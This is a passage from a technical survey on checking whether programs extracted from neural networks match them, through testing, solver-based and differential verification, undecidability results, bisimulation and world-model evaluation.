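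*On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy (2023)* found that networks could need much more training after reaching 100% validation accuracy. When training stopped after five consecutive rounds at that accuracy, the automata extracted from the networks were unstable and had many states. Longer training helped. Part of the instability may come from the extraction method, which groups internal states by clustering and can introduce complexity.

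### Choosing inputs without looking inside

A tester with no access to a system's internal states can do better than sampling at random. *IReEn* (Hajipour, Malinowski and Fritz, 2020) reconstructs hidden programs written in Karel, a small language for steering a robot around a grid. Earlier work judged a reconstruction by five examples and one held-out test, but a program can pass all six and fail on a larger set. The earlier examples also revealed information about the hidden program, because their designers knew the program and chose inputs that would exercise every branch. Random inputs often leave a branch unused, so the outputs give no evidence that it exists.

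Hajipour and colleagues' system proposes candidate programs, runs them on random inputs, keeps the best one, and uses the examples it got wrong to generate the next round of candidates. It found an approximately equivalent program in 78% of cases. These programs can only be called approximately equivalent because the final check is still a finite set of examples, and a branch that no random input reaches will be missing from both the candidate and the check.

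A tester with two specific rival accounts of a network can calculate where they differ most and test there. Patel (2026) does this in *The Symbol of the Surrogate* for networks that imitate physics simulations. Such networks learn from the output of a numerical solver, which approximates the physical law and makes systematic errors. Researchers usually test them on more output from the same solver. A good score shows that the network imitates the solver, but not whether it has learned the law alone or the solver's errors too.

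In one of Patel's cases, the law is that a wave travels at constant speed without changing shape. A solver called the upwind scheme shrinks the wave at every step. On a grid of 64 points, with Patel's settings, it multiplies the height of a wave with $k$ peaks by $\cos(\pi k/64)$ per step, while the law requires a factor of 1. For a wave with one peak the factor is 0.999, so the solver and the law nearly agree after one step. For a wave with 24 peaks it is 0.38, so one step is enough to tell them apart.

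Patel fed trained networks one pure wave at a time. The network trained on the upwind scheme multiplied the heights of the shorter waves by an average of 0.395, matching the scheme to three decimals. A network trained on another solver, which preserves height but moves short waves at the wrong speed, reproduced that error just as closely. Because Patel had formulas for two rival accounts, comparing outputs alone settled a question that any number of further tests against the same solver would have left open.

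### Comparing more than the answer

Comparing more information for each input also strengthens a test. Comparing moves in Breakout gives one of six possible results per state, while comparing the scores for all six moves would also show how close another move came to being chosen. Comparing how the output changes when part of the input is removed gives a different kind of information.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured both sorts of agreement between language models to learn when a model with public weights can stand in for one with secret weights. They gave eleven models the 3,270 questions of BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and recorded each model's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds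 changed.

For each pair of models, they calculated $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's numbers explained by a straight-line fit to the other's. The median was 0.718 for the log-odds, but only 0.451 for the effects of deleting a sentence and 0.168 for the effects of deleting a single word.

Two models can give similar answers and still respond differently when a sentence is deleted, because the effect of the deletion is a small difference between two larger numbers. Suppose deleting a sentence lowers one model's log-odds from 4.0 to 3.9 and another's from 4.1 to 3.6. The models' log-odds never differ by more than 0.3, but the deletion has five times as large an effect on the second model.

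These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that the models agree on the answers for different reasons. Two models that both tend to answer correctly will have high log-odds where the right answer is yes and low log-odds where it is no. That alone produces a high $r^2$, even if their degrees of confidence are otherwise unrelated. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions whose right answer was yes, the medians were 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for deletions. For questions whose right answer was no, the gap disappeared, with medians of 0.407 for predictions and 0.429 for deletions.

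Among questions that both models answered correctly, the order reversed, with agreement falling to about 0.2 on predictions but above 0.5 on deletions. Part of the fall on predictions is expected because keeping only correct answers leaves less variation in the log-odds to explain. The lower overall figure for deletions shows that a high score on one observation can't replace measuring the other, but given the reversal, it does not show that the models reason differently.

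Deleting part of an input still tests only a system's outputs, because the shortened question is another input and the deletion effect is the difference between two outputs. If two systems gave the same log-odds on every possible text, they would agree on every deletion effect. If their log-odds never differed by more than $\epsilon$, their deletion effects could differ by at most $2\epsilon$. Models can agree on BoolQ and disagree on deletions only because the benchmark's questions don't include the shortened versions. Changing a value inside the network is a different kind of test, because there may be no input that produces the same internal state.

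The same test would be easy to run on Breakout. The board shows the ball's trail, which reveals its direction, so a tester could erase the trail and compare the network's new move with the program's. A program that ignores the trail might guess the direction from the paddle's position, since a good player's paddle is usually already heading for the right column. It might match the network through long stretches of ordinary play, but erasing the trail could change the network's move and never the program's. The programs that Astra and Opus 5.5 extracted from Astra's network should pass this test, because they also matched the network on boards that cannot occur in play.

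## When can a test or a proof settle the whole input-output function?

If a program and a network agree on every random test, that limits how often they can disagree overall, but the limit never reaches zero. To establish functional equivalence, a tester must also know something besides the test results, such as a complete list of the inputs, a cap on how many internal states the network can have, or the network's weights.

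### Trying every input

If the domain is finite, the tester can run both systems on every input. Eleftheriadis and colleagues trained small networks to detect three or more consecutive ones in a string of 10 bits. Only 1,024 strings of that length exist, so a laptop can compare two of these networks on all of them almost instantly. Matching outputs on every string would prove the two networks equivalent.

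The proof assumes that both systems are deterministic and that the program always finishes. If the program runs forever on some input, the tester has no answer to compare and can't tell an endless loop from a slow calculation. A time limit solves this if the tester counts a late answer as a mismatch.

Each extra input bit doubles the number of runs an exhaustive test needs. At a million comparisons a second, testing every 40-bit input takes about 13 days. The Breakout network has 600 inputs, and if each is 0 or 1, there are $2^{600}$, or about $4 \times 10^{180}$, possible input arrays.

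### Capping the number of states

Systems with memory raise a different problem, because their input sequences can be arbitrarily long. Suppose a program always outputs 0, and a tester wants to know whether a network with memory does the same. The network might output 0 for $k$ steps and 1 from then on. A test finds the difference only if it runs for more than $k$ steps, so a tester who doesn't know $k$ can't tell how long the test needs to be.

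Edward Moore proved a general version of this in 1956, in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*. He studied finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of states and use the current state and the input to determine the output and the next state. For any such machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that would produce the same results in that experiment but behave differently in some other experiment.

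But to count exactly $k$ steps, outputting 0 at each, the network needs at least $k+1$ states, one for each step and another in which it outputs 1. If the tester knows that the network has at most $m$ states, and there is only one kind of input, a test of $m$ steps is enough. By then the network has either been in all of its states or returned to an earlier one and started to repeat, so if it has output only 0, it will always output 0.

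M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 extended this idea to machines with many possible inputs. Suppose that the program has $n$ states, no two of which behave alike, and that the network has at most $m$ states, where $m$ is at least $n$. The tester resets both systems before each test and then feeds them a sequence in three parts:

1. inputs that take the program to one of its states, with or without one further input, so that the suite as a whole exercises every transition;
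2. up to $m-n$ more inputs, in every possible combination, in case the network has states that the program lacks;
3. inputs that reveal which state the program is in, chosen so that any two states respond differently to at least one such sequence.

If the outputs match throughout this finite suite, the two machines are equivalent.

The second part makes the test suite large, because with $q$ possible inputs, the number of combinations grows like $q^{m-n}$. A combination lock shows that no cleverer suite can avoid this. Suppose a machine accepts digits and outputs 0 until someone enters a secret six-digit code. It needs only six states to track how many digits have been right so far. To distinguish it from a program that always outputs 0, a tester may have to try all one million codes.

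For the Breakout network, which has no memory, the method amounts to trying every board. A recurrent network has a maximum number of states, because a computer stores its memory in a fixed number of bits. But a memory of 32 numbers with 32 bits each has $2^{1024}$ possible settings. If the suite is run on the assumption that a trained network behaves like a machine with at most 20 states, the guarantee holds only if that assumption is true.

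Comparing two machines is much easier if both are given as explicit tables of states. A computer can then follow the pairs of states that the two machines reach on the same input and look for a pair with different outputs. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes that this takes polynomial time for deterministic automata, so the work grows manageably with the number of states. For nondeterministic automata, which may have several next states, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and no efficient method is known. A trained network does not come with such a table, and producing one is the hard part of extraction.

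### Asking a solver for a counterexample

A proof that uses the network's weights can cover infinitely many inputs at once. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, a test checks a single input vector, while formal verification covers every input in a region. A verifier searches for a counterexample and proves the property if it can show that none exists.

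Eleftheriadis and colleagues gave an early general formulation for comparing two networks. They used an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. The constraints are the equations of both networks and the requirement that their outputs differ. If the solver returns "satisfiable", it also supplies an input on which the networks differ. If it returns "unsatisfiable", the networks are equivalent.

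The tiny network from the start makes a convenient example. Its units are ReLUs, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If $z_1 = -2x_1 + x_2 + 1$ is the weighted sum for the unit $h_1$, the constraint is

$$(z_1 \ge 0 \;\wedge\; h_1 = z_1) \;\vee\; (z_1 < 0 \;\wedge\; h_1 = 0),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". Program B's if-statement has the same form, so the solver can compare a network with a program just as it compares two networks.

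Suppose that both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The other unit's sum, $x_1 + 2x_2 + 1$, is then always positive, so the solver only has to consider two cases. If $z_1 \ge 0$, the network's first score is

$$2(-2x_1 + x_2 + 1) - (x_1 + 2x_2 + 1) + 2 = 3 - 5x_1,$$

which is exactly what program B returns. The second score also matches, and so do both scores when $z_1 < 0$. The constraint that some score differs therefore contradicts the others, and the solver answers "unsatisfiable". Without the limits on the inputs, the solver would find a counterexample such as $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = -2$.

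Six tests could have established the same result. Within each case, both systems compute linear functions of two inputs. Three points that don't lie on a line determine such a function, so three matches at such points are enough for each case. But this works only because the tester knows where the cases begin and end. Without that knowledge, the two systems could agree on any finite set of tests and still differ on another input.

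For larger networks, finding a disagreement was much easier than proving that there was none. When Eleftheriadis and colleagues compared pairs of networks for recognising handwritten digits, the solver took 2 to 45 seconds to find an input for which the two networks gave different scores. It took about 24 minutes to prove that a network with 5.6 million parameters was equivalent to an exact copy of itself, and such a proof is unusually easy, presumably because the two sets of equations are the same.

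The team then slightly changed one parameter in a network with 7,960 parameters. The solver proved within 30 seconds that the scores stayed within a loose tolerance, but it could not prove in ten minutes that the top answer stayed the same. With two changed parameters, it reached the time limit on every property they tried. It also ran out of time checking whether the networks in each of the two largest 10-bit pairs gave the same top answers, although trying all 1,024 inputs would have answered that at once.

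### Tracking the difference between two networks

A faster approach computes bounds on what the networks can output over a whole region of inputs. The simplest version bounds each network separately, which discards information about how their values are related. In the tiny network, $h_1$ ranges from 0 to 2 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Separate bounds for the network and an exact copy therefore allow their values of $h_1$ to differ by as much as 2, although the two values are always equal.

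Differential verification bounds the difference itself, layer by layer. Let $x$ and $y$ be the values entering corresponding layers of the two networks, and let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the layers' weights. Then

$$W_1x - W_2y = W_1(x-y) + (W_1-W_2)y.$$

The term with $x-y$ carries forward the difference so far, and the other term adds the effect of the difference in weights. For a network and its exact copy, both terms are always zero. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) works through such a case, in which tracking the difference proves equivalence while the separate bounds accumulate error. (The layer-by-layer comparison resembles a bisimulation, but its purpose here is only to bound the difference in outputs.)

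*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern, Janzen and colleagues, 2025) presents VeryDiff, a tool built on this principle. Its bounds are exact for a unit that is always on or always off in the region, but usually approximate for a unit that can be either. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, VeryDiff splits the region in half and tries again on each part, but it may never reach an answer.

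The team also proposed a new kind of equivalence, for networks that classify inputs. Removing units from a network, which is called pruning, almost always changes some answers, usually where the original was unsure. So the new property requires the same top answer only where the original network has a confidence of at least $\delta$. Confidence here means the network's largest softmax output. (Softmax converts scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.) VeryDiff replaces this condition with a simpler one on the scores. If answer $i$ has a confidence of at least $\delta$, its score $z_i$ exceeds every other score $z_j$ by at least

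$$z_i - z_j \ge \ln\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

For $\delta = 0.9$, the gap is about 2.2. With more than two possible answers, some inputs have this gap but confidence below $\delta$. VeryDiff checks those inputs too, so its proofs remain valid, but it has to discard any apparent counterexamples whose confidence is below $\delta$.

The table below shows results on three tasks. In each task, the second network is a pruned version of the first. The time limits and network sizes come from the appendix to the preprint *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024).

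| Task | Property | Inputs | Hidden units | Time limit | Queries | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | scores within 0.05 | 5 | 250 | 2 minutes | 306 | 150 | 153 |
| Handwritten digits | scores within 1 | 784 | 200 | 2 minutes | 701 | 352 | 62 |
| Particle collisions | same answer where confident | 16 | 40 to 160 | 10 minutes | 1,600 | 77 | 1,427 |

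VeryDiff proved or refuted nearly all the queries on aircraft warnings. It left about two fifths of one set of digit queries unresolved, although each query covered only small changes to one image. On another set of 3,200 digit queries, which included networks with three layers of 1,024 units, it proved 484 and refuted 310, leaving about three quarters unresolved.

The particle networks come closer to a test of the whole function, because their regions extend up to three standard deviations in every input. Most of the refutations probably reflect real damage from pruning, which cut the accuracy of some networks from about 75% to below 40%. VeryDiff proved 77 of the 1,600 queries, while α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier, proved only 18. One proof at 90% confidence, for a network with two layers of 20 units, took 300 seconds. Some of the proofs cover very few inputs, because queries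 went up to a confidence of 0.9999999, which a network may rarely reach.

Differential verification works best when the two networks have similar weights. A program extracted from a network usually has no matching layers, so there is no difference to track until the outputs. Using VeryDiff on program B would first require converting it into a network with the same number of layers. A general solver can compare the program and the network directly, but without the advantage of tracking differences layer by layer.

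### Proofs at the scale of language models

Equivalence checks can handle much larger networks when the two implementations share most of their structure. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the Hugging Face Transformers version of a language model with the version in vLLM, a system for running models faster. The two versions have the same weights but may store them in different layouts or combine several operations into one.

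The tool Emerge matches the weights first. Identical operations with equal inputs must have equal outputs, so Emerge can carry equality from one operation to the next without analyzing what the weights do. Where the operations differ, it looks for intermediate results that agree in an actual run and proposes a general rule to explain the match. It then checks the rule with a solver if it can.

Solvers cannot analyze the code inside some fast routines, so Emerge checks the rules for those routines on random inputs. In its example with the language model GPT-2, one such rule covers attention, the operation through which a Transformer combines information from different words. The conclusion that the two versions are equivalent then rests partly on tests, which can miss rare exceptions. Emerge is still useful for finding errors. It detected 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new problems that developers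 confirmed.

Emerge succeeds because the two versions it compares carry out much the same calculation on the same weights. A decompiled program is interesting because it replaces the weights with something simpler, so these results don't suggest that anyone could soon prove a short program equivalent to a large language model.

### What no method can decide

Even with faster tools, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it computes the same function as a particular network. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that this limit applies to any property of the function a program computes, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, a program might first carry out some unrelated calculation and then return the network's move. It is equivalent to the network only if the calculation ends, and no algorithm can determine that in general.

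Rice's theorem applies to arbitrary programs with unlimited loops and memory, but a program for Breakout can be much simpler. Even if it uses a loop to follow the ball, the board is small enough for the programmer to cap the number of steps, and a solver can then write out each step separately.

Loops also cause difficulty in ordinary software. *Faultless* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2026) presents a tool for comparing C functions, including ones that a neural network has reconstructed from compiled code. The tool assumes that each loop in one function corresponds to a loop in the other, and checks that matching iterations have the same effects. It reports either "equivalent" or "unable to show equivalent", and 90.1% of its checks on a set of realistic functions took less than a second. A method can therefore often answer whether two functions are equivalent, even though undecidability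 rules out one that always does.

Feedforward networks, which have no memory, are easier in principle. If every unit is a ReLU and the tester fixes which units are on, the network becomes a linear function, and standard methods can quickly check whether a disagreement is possible. But $u$ units can have up to $2^u$ on-off patterns. Teuber and colleagues prove that, with exact arithmetic, deciding whether two ReLU networks give different top answers anywhere in a region with flat boundaries is NP-complete. Earlier work had shown the same for deciding whether their scores differ by more than a tolerance. No known method for NP-complete problems avoids exponential time in the worst case.

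The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. For inputs that are 0 or 1, the expression

$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - a - b - c)$$

is 1 if at least one of $a$, $b$ and $c$ is 1, and 0 otherwise. With many such units, a network can reach a certain output only if all the conditions of a puzzle hold at once. Proving that it never reaches that output means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

Equivalence can be even harder to decide for recurrent networks. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, study networks that assign a weight to every string of symbols, as a language model assigns probabilities. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units, and their connection weights and internal values are fractions of unlimited precision. No algorithm can always decide whether such a network and a probabilistic finite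 automaton (a finite-state machine that assigns probabilities to strings) give every string the same weight.

Unlimited precision matters because it lets a single number store unlimited information in its digits. Two such numbers can serve as the memory of a general-purpose computer. Marzouk and de la Higuera build a network that simulates an arbitrary computation, with one unit that stays at 0 until the computation ends. Until then, the network gives the same weights as a simple automaton, so the two are equivalent only if the computation never ends. The network works like the machine that outputs 0 for $k$ steps and then 1, but with no upper limit on $k$.

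| Systems compared | Assumptions | Difficulty of deciding equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Any program and a given function | unlimited loops and memory | undecidable |
| ReLU recurrent network and probabilistic automaton, all strings | one hidden layer, unlimited precision | undecidable |
| The same, strings up to a given length | one hidden layer, unlimited precision | at least exponential time in the worst case |
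| Two ReLU feedforward networks | exact arithmetic, region with flat boundaries | decidable, but no efficient method known |
| Two deterministic finite automata | explicit tables of states | polynomial time |

### Real networks are finite

No real network has unlimited precision, so the undecidability does not apply to real networks. A network that stores its memory in a fixed number of bits has finitely many states, so a tester with unlimited time could settle every question about it. If the inputs also have a maximum length, trying all of them would be enough. But the numbers of possible states and inputs are usually both far too large for this to help in practice.

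Finite precision does not make every problem easy. Marzouk and de la Higuera also ask whether the probabilities that a network and an automaton assign to a string of limited length ever differ by more than a set amount. This problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, even when the network needs only two bits for each weight and hidden value. However, the network in their proof is trivial and all the difficulty comes from the automaton, so the result is little evidence of how hard it is to compare trained networks with automata.

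Finite precision also complicates proofs, because solvers usually assume exact arithmetic while computers round. Two algebraically equal formulas can round differently, and a small difference can change the chosen action when two scores are nearly tied. According to the preprint on VeryDiff, no available equivalence tool came with a principled argument that its proofs account for rounding. It also reports 13 cases in which the verifier Marabou returned a false counterexample while the other tools certified equivalence.

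Verifying the code as it runs, including rounding, is harder. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that general software verifiers solved only a single-digit percentage of whole-network problems. Networks of 64 to 512 units were at the limit of what they could handle.

Even a proof that accounts for the number format holds only for that format. *EquivFusion* (2026) describes a tool that compares a model written in PyTorch with a circuit design for the same calculation. With 8-bit inputs and outputs, the tool's solver proved the two equivalent. When the developers extended both designs to 32-bit outputs, the solver found they were not equivalent.

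### How the weights can shrink the problem

Worst-case results apply to the hardest networks of a given kind, and a particular network may be much easier to check. In the tiny network, one of the two units is always on when the inputs lie between 0 and 1, which leaves two cases to check instead of four. A checker can also ignore any unit whose outgoing weights are all zero. If the 32 units in the Breakout network's first layer were ReLUs, keeping only the 6 that affect the output would reduce the on-off patterns in that layer from $2^{32}$, or about four billion, to 64.

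Unused inputs help even more. A short script that looks for zero weights could confirm the decompilers' finding that the bricks never affect the move. Suppose that it also showed that the network reads only the copies of the board for the ball, its trail and the paddle. The ball and the trail can each be in at most 100 cells, and the paddle can be in at most 10 places on its row. That leaves

$$100 \times 100 \times 10 = 100{,}000$$

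combinations, about twice the number of game states that Goworek and colleagues tested. If the program ignores the bricks too, which a reader can check in its code, trying all 100,000 would prove that it chooses the same move as the network on every board with one ball, one trail and one paddle. No assumption about sampling would be necessary. The tester could run both systems in their normal number format, so rounding would not matter either, as long as later runs round in the same way.

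The 49,189 matches do not amount to this proof, because many of those states probably differ only in their bricks and so repeat the same combination. The programs' matches on impossible boards would complete it only if those tests happened to cover every missing combination.

An ordinarily trained network would be harder to check, because it uses nearly all its weights and the bricks would probably affect its scores at least slightly. For each of the 100,000 combinations, a verifier could calculate a bound on how far any arrangement of bricks might shift the scores. If the top action leads by more than that bound, the bricks can't change the move, and one test covers all $2^{100}$ arrangements for that combination. The remaining combinations would need a finer analysis, and their number depends on the network.

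## Do matching outputs show matching internal states?

A proof that a program and a network agree on every input covers only their outputs. If both have memory, the program's internal states might correspond to the network's at each step, or they might be organised quite differently. Bisimulation defines this correspondence precisely.

For two machines that receive an input, give an output and move to a new state at each step, every pair of related states must meet two conditions:

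1. For every step that the first machine can take from its state, the second can take a step with the same input and output, and the two new states are again a pair.
2. The same holds with the machines swapped.

The machines are bisimilar if such a relation pairs their starting states.

### Deterministic machines

Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, gives an example of a machine with two states, here called E and O. The machine outputs 0 in E and 1 in O. The input "continue" switches the state and "stay" leaves it unchanged, so repeated "continue" inputs produce 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on.

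A four-state machine can produce the same outputs as the machine with states E and O. The input "continue" moves it round a ring of states 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it outputs 0 in states 1 and 3, and 1 in states 2 and 4. We can pair E with 1 and 3, and O with 2 and 4. From the pair (E, 3), for instance, "continue" makes both machines output 0 and leads to the pair (O, 4). With four pairs and two inputs, there are eight such checks, and all of them succeed. These checks establish that the machines are bisimilar, so their outputs agree on infinitely many input sequences.

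*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to monitoring software for experimental aircraft. One example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures. The original program describes the temperatures as an endless stream. The compiled version keeps five numbers in an array, marks the oldest and overwrites it at each step. The bisimulation pairs a point in the stream with an array if the stream's five current values equal the array's entries, read from the mark onwards. Both versions start with five values of 19.5 degrees. After a reading of 38.2 degrees, both averages rise to 23.2 and both versions turn the heating off.

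The team's tool covers every possible reading by having a solver prove 44 small statements about a single step from arbitrary paired states. These proofs, together with a check of the starting values, guarantee equal outputs at every later step. On other programs, the tool found real errors, including compiled code that returned 1 for the sign of 0.

Scott and colleagues infer matching outputs from matching states. For deterministic machines, matching outputs also imply matching states. Suppose two machines give the same outputs on every input sequence. Pair a state $s$ of one with a state $t$ of the other whenever the machines would give the same outputs from $s$ and $t$ on every future input sequence. The starting states are a pair by assumption. When the machines receive an input $a$ in any paired states $s$ and $t$, their outputs match and they move to states $s'$ and $t'$. If some sequence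 $w$ produced different outputs from $s'$ and $t'$, then $a$ followed by $w$ would produce different outputs from $s$ and $t$, which is impossible because $s$ and $t$ are a pair. So $s'$ and $t'$ are also a pair, and this pairing is a bisimulation.

The proof requires agreement on all input sequences, which a finite test suite can establish only if the tester knows an upper limit on the number of states. But even a few tests can show that a deterministic machine was in different states after two input histories, if the same continuation produces different outputs after each.

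Two input histories belong to the same group if every continuation produces the same outputs after both. The smallest machine with the same outputs has one state for each group, which is the idea behind the Myhill–Nerode theorem of the 1950s. The alternating machine has two groups, the histories with an even number of "continue" inputs and those with an odd number. Any deterministic network that reproduces its outputs must therefore track whether that number is even or odd, but it may also track more. The four-state machine tracks the remainder when that number is divided by four, although its outputs depend only on whether the number is even or odd.

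### Branching early or late

A nondeterministic system can take several different steps from the same state. For example, a drinks machine might clunk when a coin drops, then hum, then pour tea or coffee. In an early-branching version, the clunk leads to one of two humming states, one always followed by tea and the other by coffee. A late-branching version has a single humming state that can lead to either drink.

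A trace is a sequence of events that a system can produce. Both versions have the same complete traces, clunk–hum–tea and clunk–hum–coffee. Kappé, Silva and Wagemaker (2025), in *Kleene Algebra*, a textbook on algebraic laws for programs, write systems like these as expressions, with a dot for "followed by" and a plus sign for a choice:

$$\text{early} = \text{clunk}\cdot\text{hum}\cdot\text{tea} \;+\; \text{clunk}\cdot\text{hum}\cdot\text{coffee}$$

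$$\text{late} = \text{clunk}\cdot(\text{hum}\cdot\text{tea} \;+\; \text{hum}\cdot\text{coffee})$$

If the meaning of an expression is its set of traces, the two expressions are equal by the same distributive law that expands $x(y+z)$ to $xy + xz$ in ordinary algebra.

But the two versions are not bisimilar. After a clunk, the early machine can be in the humming state that leads only to tea. A bisimulation would have to pair that state with the late machine's one humming state, but from there the late machine can pour coffee, a step the early machine cannot match.

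The proof for deterministic machines fails here because the clunk can lead to more than one new state. The two early humming states together have the same possible futures as the late one, but neither does on its own. Pairing the late state with the set of both early states would restore the match. Grouping states into sets this way is the standard method for turning a nondeterministic automaton into a deterministic one, but the early machine is only ever in one state at a time, not a set of them.

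### Adding probabilities

*On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* (Zubia and Jansen, 2026) studies the same gap in random systems. A hidden Markov model moves at random among states that an observer can't see, and emits a random symbol from each. Two models are output equivalent if they give every sequence of symbols the same probability. If both drinks machines branch with equal chances, they are output equivalent, because each produces clunk–hum–tea and clunk–hum–coffee with probability ½ each.

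State-based probabilistic bisimulation is stricter. It allows two hidden states in the same group only if they emit each symbol with the same probability and have the same total probability of moving into each group. The probability of moving to tea is ½ for the late humming state, 1 for one early humming state and 0 for the other. All three states emit only a hum, but no two can share a group, so the machines are not bisimilar.

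Zubia and Jansen note that other researchers use "bisimulation" for a weaker relation, which compares probability distributions over hidden states. After a clunk, an observer who knows the early machine's design would give each of its humming states a probability of ½. Future outputs have the same probabilities under that distribution as they do from the late machine's single state. This weaker relation is equivalent to output equivalence, so matching outputs always establish it.

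A tester who has the full description of both models can easily check whether their outputs are equivalent. By a classical theorem of Azaria Paz, two models with $n$ and $n'$ hidden states are output-equivalent if they give the same probability to every sequence of at most $n + n' - 1$ symbols. If the drinks machines repeat their last symbol forever, they have four and five states, so checking sequences of up to eight symbols is enough. The theorem requires exact probabilities, though, and a tester who only samples outputs has to estimate them. It is harder to decide whether a family of candidate models contains one with the same outputs as a given model but no bisimulation to it. Zubia and Jansen prove that this is NP-hard even for families that only leave some of the given model's probabilities open.

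A more powerful experiment can distinguish the two drinks machines. The experimenter stops a machine while it is humming, makes an exact copy of it, and lets the original and the copy finish. With the early machine, both pour the same drink, but with the late machine they pour different drinks half the time. The late machine has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of showing no difference in ten such experiments.

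In *Bisimulation through Probabilistic Testing* (1991), Kim Larsen and Arne Skou showed that tests of this kind can tell non-bisimilar processes apart with a probability as close to 1 as the tester likes. They assumed that the tester can copy a process in its current state as often as necessary, and that every possible step has at least some fixed minimum probability. Without that minimum, the late machine might pour coffee only once in a billion runs, and its copies would almost always agree.

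A tester can copy the state of a network running on their own computer by saving the numbers in its memory and restoring them later. Each copy then needs fresh random numbers, or the copies will agree just because they used the same ones. A tester who can only send inputs to someone else's system may be unable to copy its state.

In *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, Nixon (2026) fixes how much memory the testers have and how many steps they can take, then merges all the histories that none of them can tell apart. The result is the smallest description that preserves everything those testers can observe. A tester with more memory might still distinguish some of the merged histories.

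### Systems that nearly agree

Trained networks seldom match a program exactly, so in practice we need to know whether nearly matching outputs imply nearly matching states. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that this inference can fail badly.

Exact agreement on the legal next moves after every possible history would prove that a generator had the rules right, but near agreement proves very little. In a simplified Connect-4, for example, players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if its column has room. On a board with 1,000 rows, a generator that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board names a legal move in more than 99% of states.

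Comparing legal next moves is a weak test of whether internal states match, because different boards often allow the same next moves. If column 1 has room for one disk on one board and two on another, one disk in column 1 is legal on both boards. A second disk there separates the boards because it is legal on only one of them. For one pair of boards in the paper, the shortest separating sequence has four moves, while about $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ sequences of 29 moves do not separate them.

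Vafa and colleagues therefore compare what a network accepts after different histories. It accepts a continuation if it gives every symbol in it more than a small threshold probability. They propose two tests:

- The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same true state. The network should accept the same continuations after both.
- The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different true states, and looks at the shortest continuations that are legal after one but not after the other. Recall is the share of these that the network also accepts after the first history only. Precision is the share of the network's own separating continuations that really do separate the states.

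The same behavior can earn a network a high score on one test and a low score on the other. The random generator accepts every continuation after every history, so its compression score is perfect but its recall is 0.

The team then trained Transformers on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan, where the true states are 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. The networks chose a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. Their activations also appeared to encode the taxi's current location. But the networks did poorly on the new tests. The street map the team reconstructed from each network's outputs looked little like Manhattan, with streets in physically impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. When the team forced detours, the networks' route planning broke down.

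Training on shortest routes may lead a network to give a legal but pointless turn a low probability, which the tests then count as a rejection. This can't fully explain the results, because the team also trained networks on random walks through the city, and the detours caused real failures.

In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues test a network's states by training it a little further on a new task whose answers depend only on the true state. They then check whether the network extends what it has learned in the same way to inputs that share a state, and differently to inputs that do not. Networks that predicted planetary orbits well failed to apply Newtonian mechanics to new tasks. Networks trained on the board game Othello seemed to group positions by their legal next moves, which is coarser than grouping them by the full board.

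### When small differences in output do little harm

Cifuentes looks for conditions under which nearly matching outputs imply similar states. He studies transducers, machines whose output and next state can both be random. An approximate reduction with error $\delta$ maps each state of one transducer to a state of another. For any input, the probability of any pair of output and next state may differ by at most $\delta$ between the two.

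In general, transducers with matching outputs are not guaranteed to have matching internal states. Cifuentes constructs an output behaviour whose implementations differ so much that using any one of them as a common simplification of the rest gives an error of 1, the largest possible. Using some other transducer as the common simplification can't reduce the error below ½.

Matching outputs again guarantee related internal states if both machines are predictive transducers. The current state of a predictive transducer gives no information about the future beyond what past inputs and outputs already give. The early drinks machine is not predictive, because its humming state determines the drink before any output reveals it. In a predictive version, the drink would stay undetermined until the machine poured it. Each input-output behaviour has one smallest predictive transducer, with one state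 for each group of histories that give the same predictions. Every predictive transducer with that behaviour reduces to it exactly.

But a rare history can make internal states differ even when outputs nearly match. Cifuentes describes a series of behaviours that differ from a given one by ½, then ¼, then ⅛ and so on, yet any reduction between the smallest predictive forms has an error of at least ½. A very unlikely history barely affects the overall outputs, but it can still lead to a separate state with its own forecasts. The taxi networks may have a similar problem, since detours are rare in ordinary rides and hardly affect the average score.

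The remedy is to compare the original system's forecasts with the second system's after every possible history, however unlikely. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between their forecasts after the same history, and let $\Delta$ be the smallest difference between the forecasts of any two states in the original system's smallest form. If the same histories are possible in both systems and $\varepsilon$ is below both 1 and $\Delta/2$, every predictive transducer for the second system's behaviour reduces to that smallest form with an error of at most $\varepsilon$.

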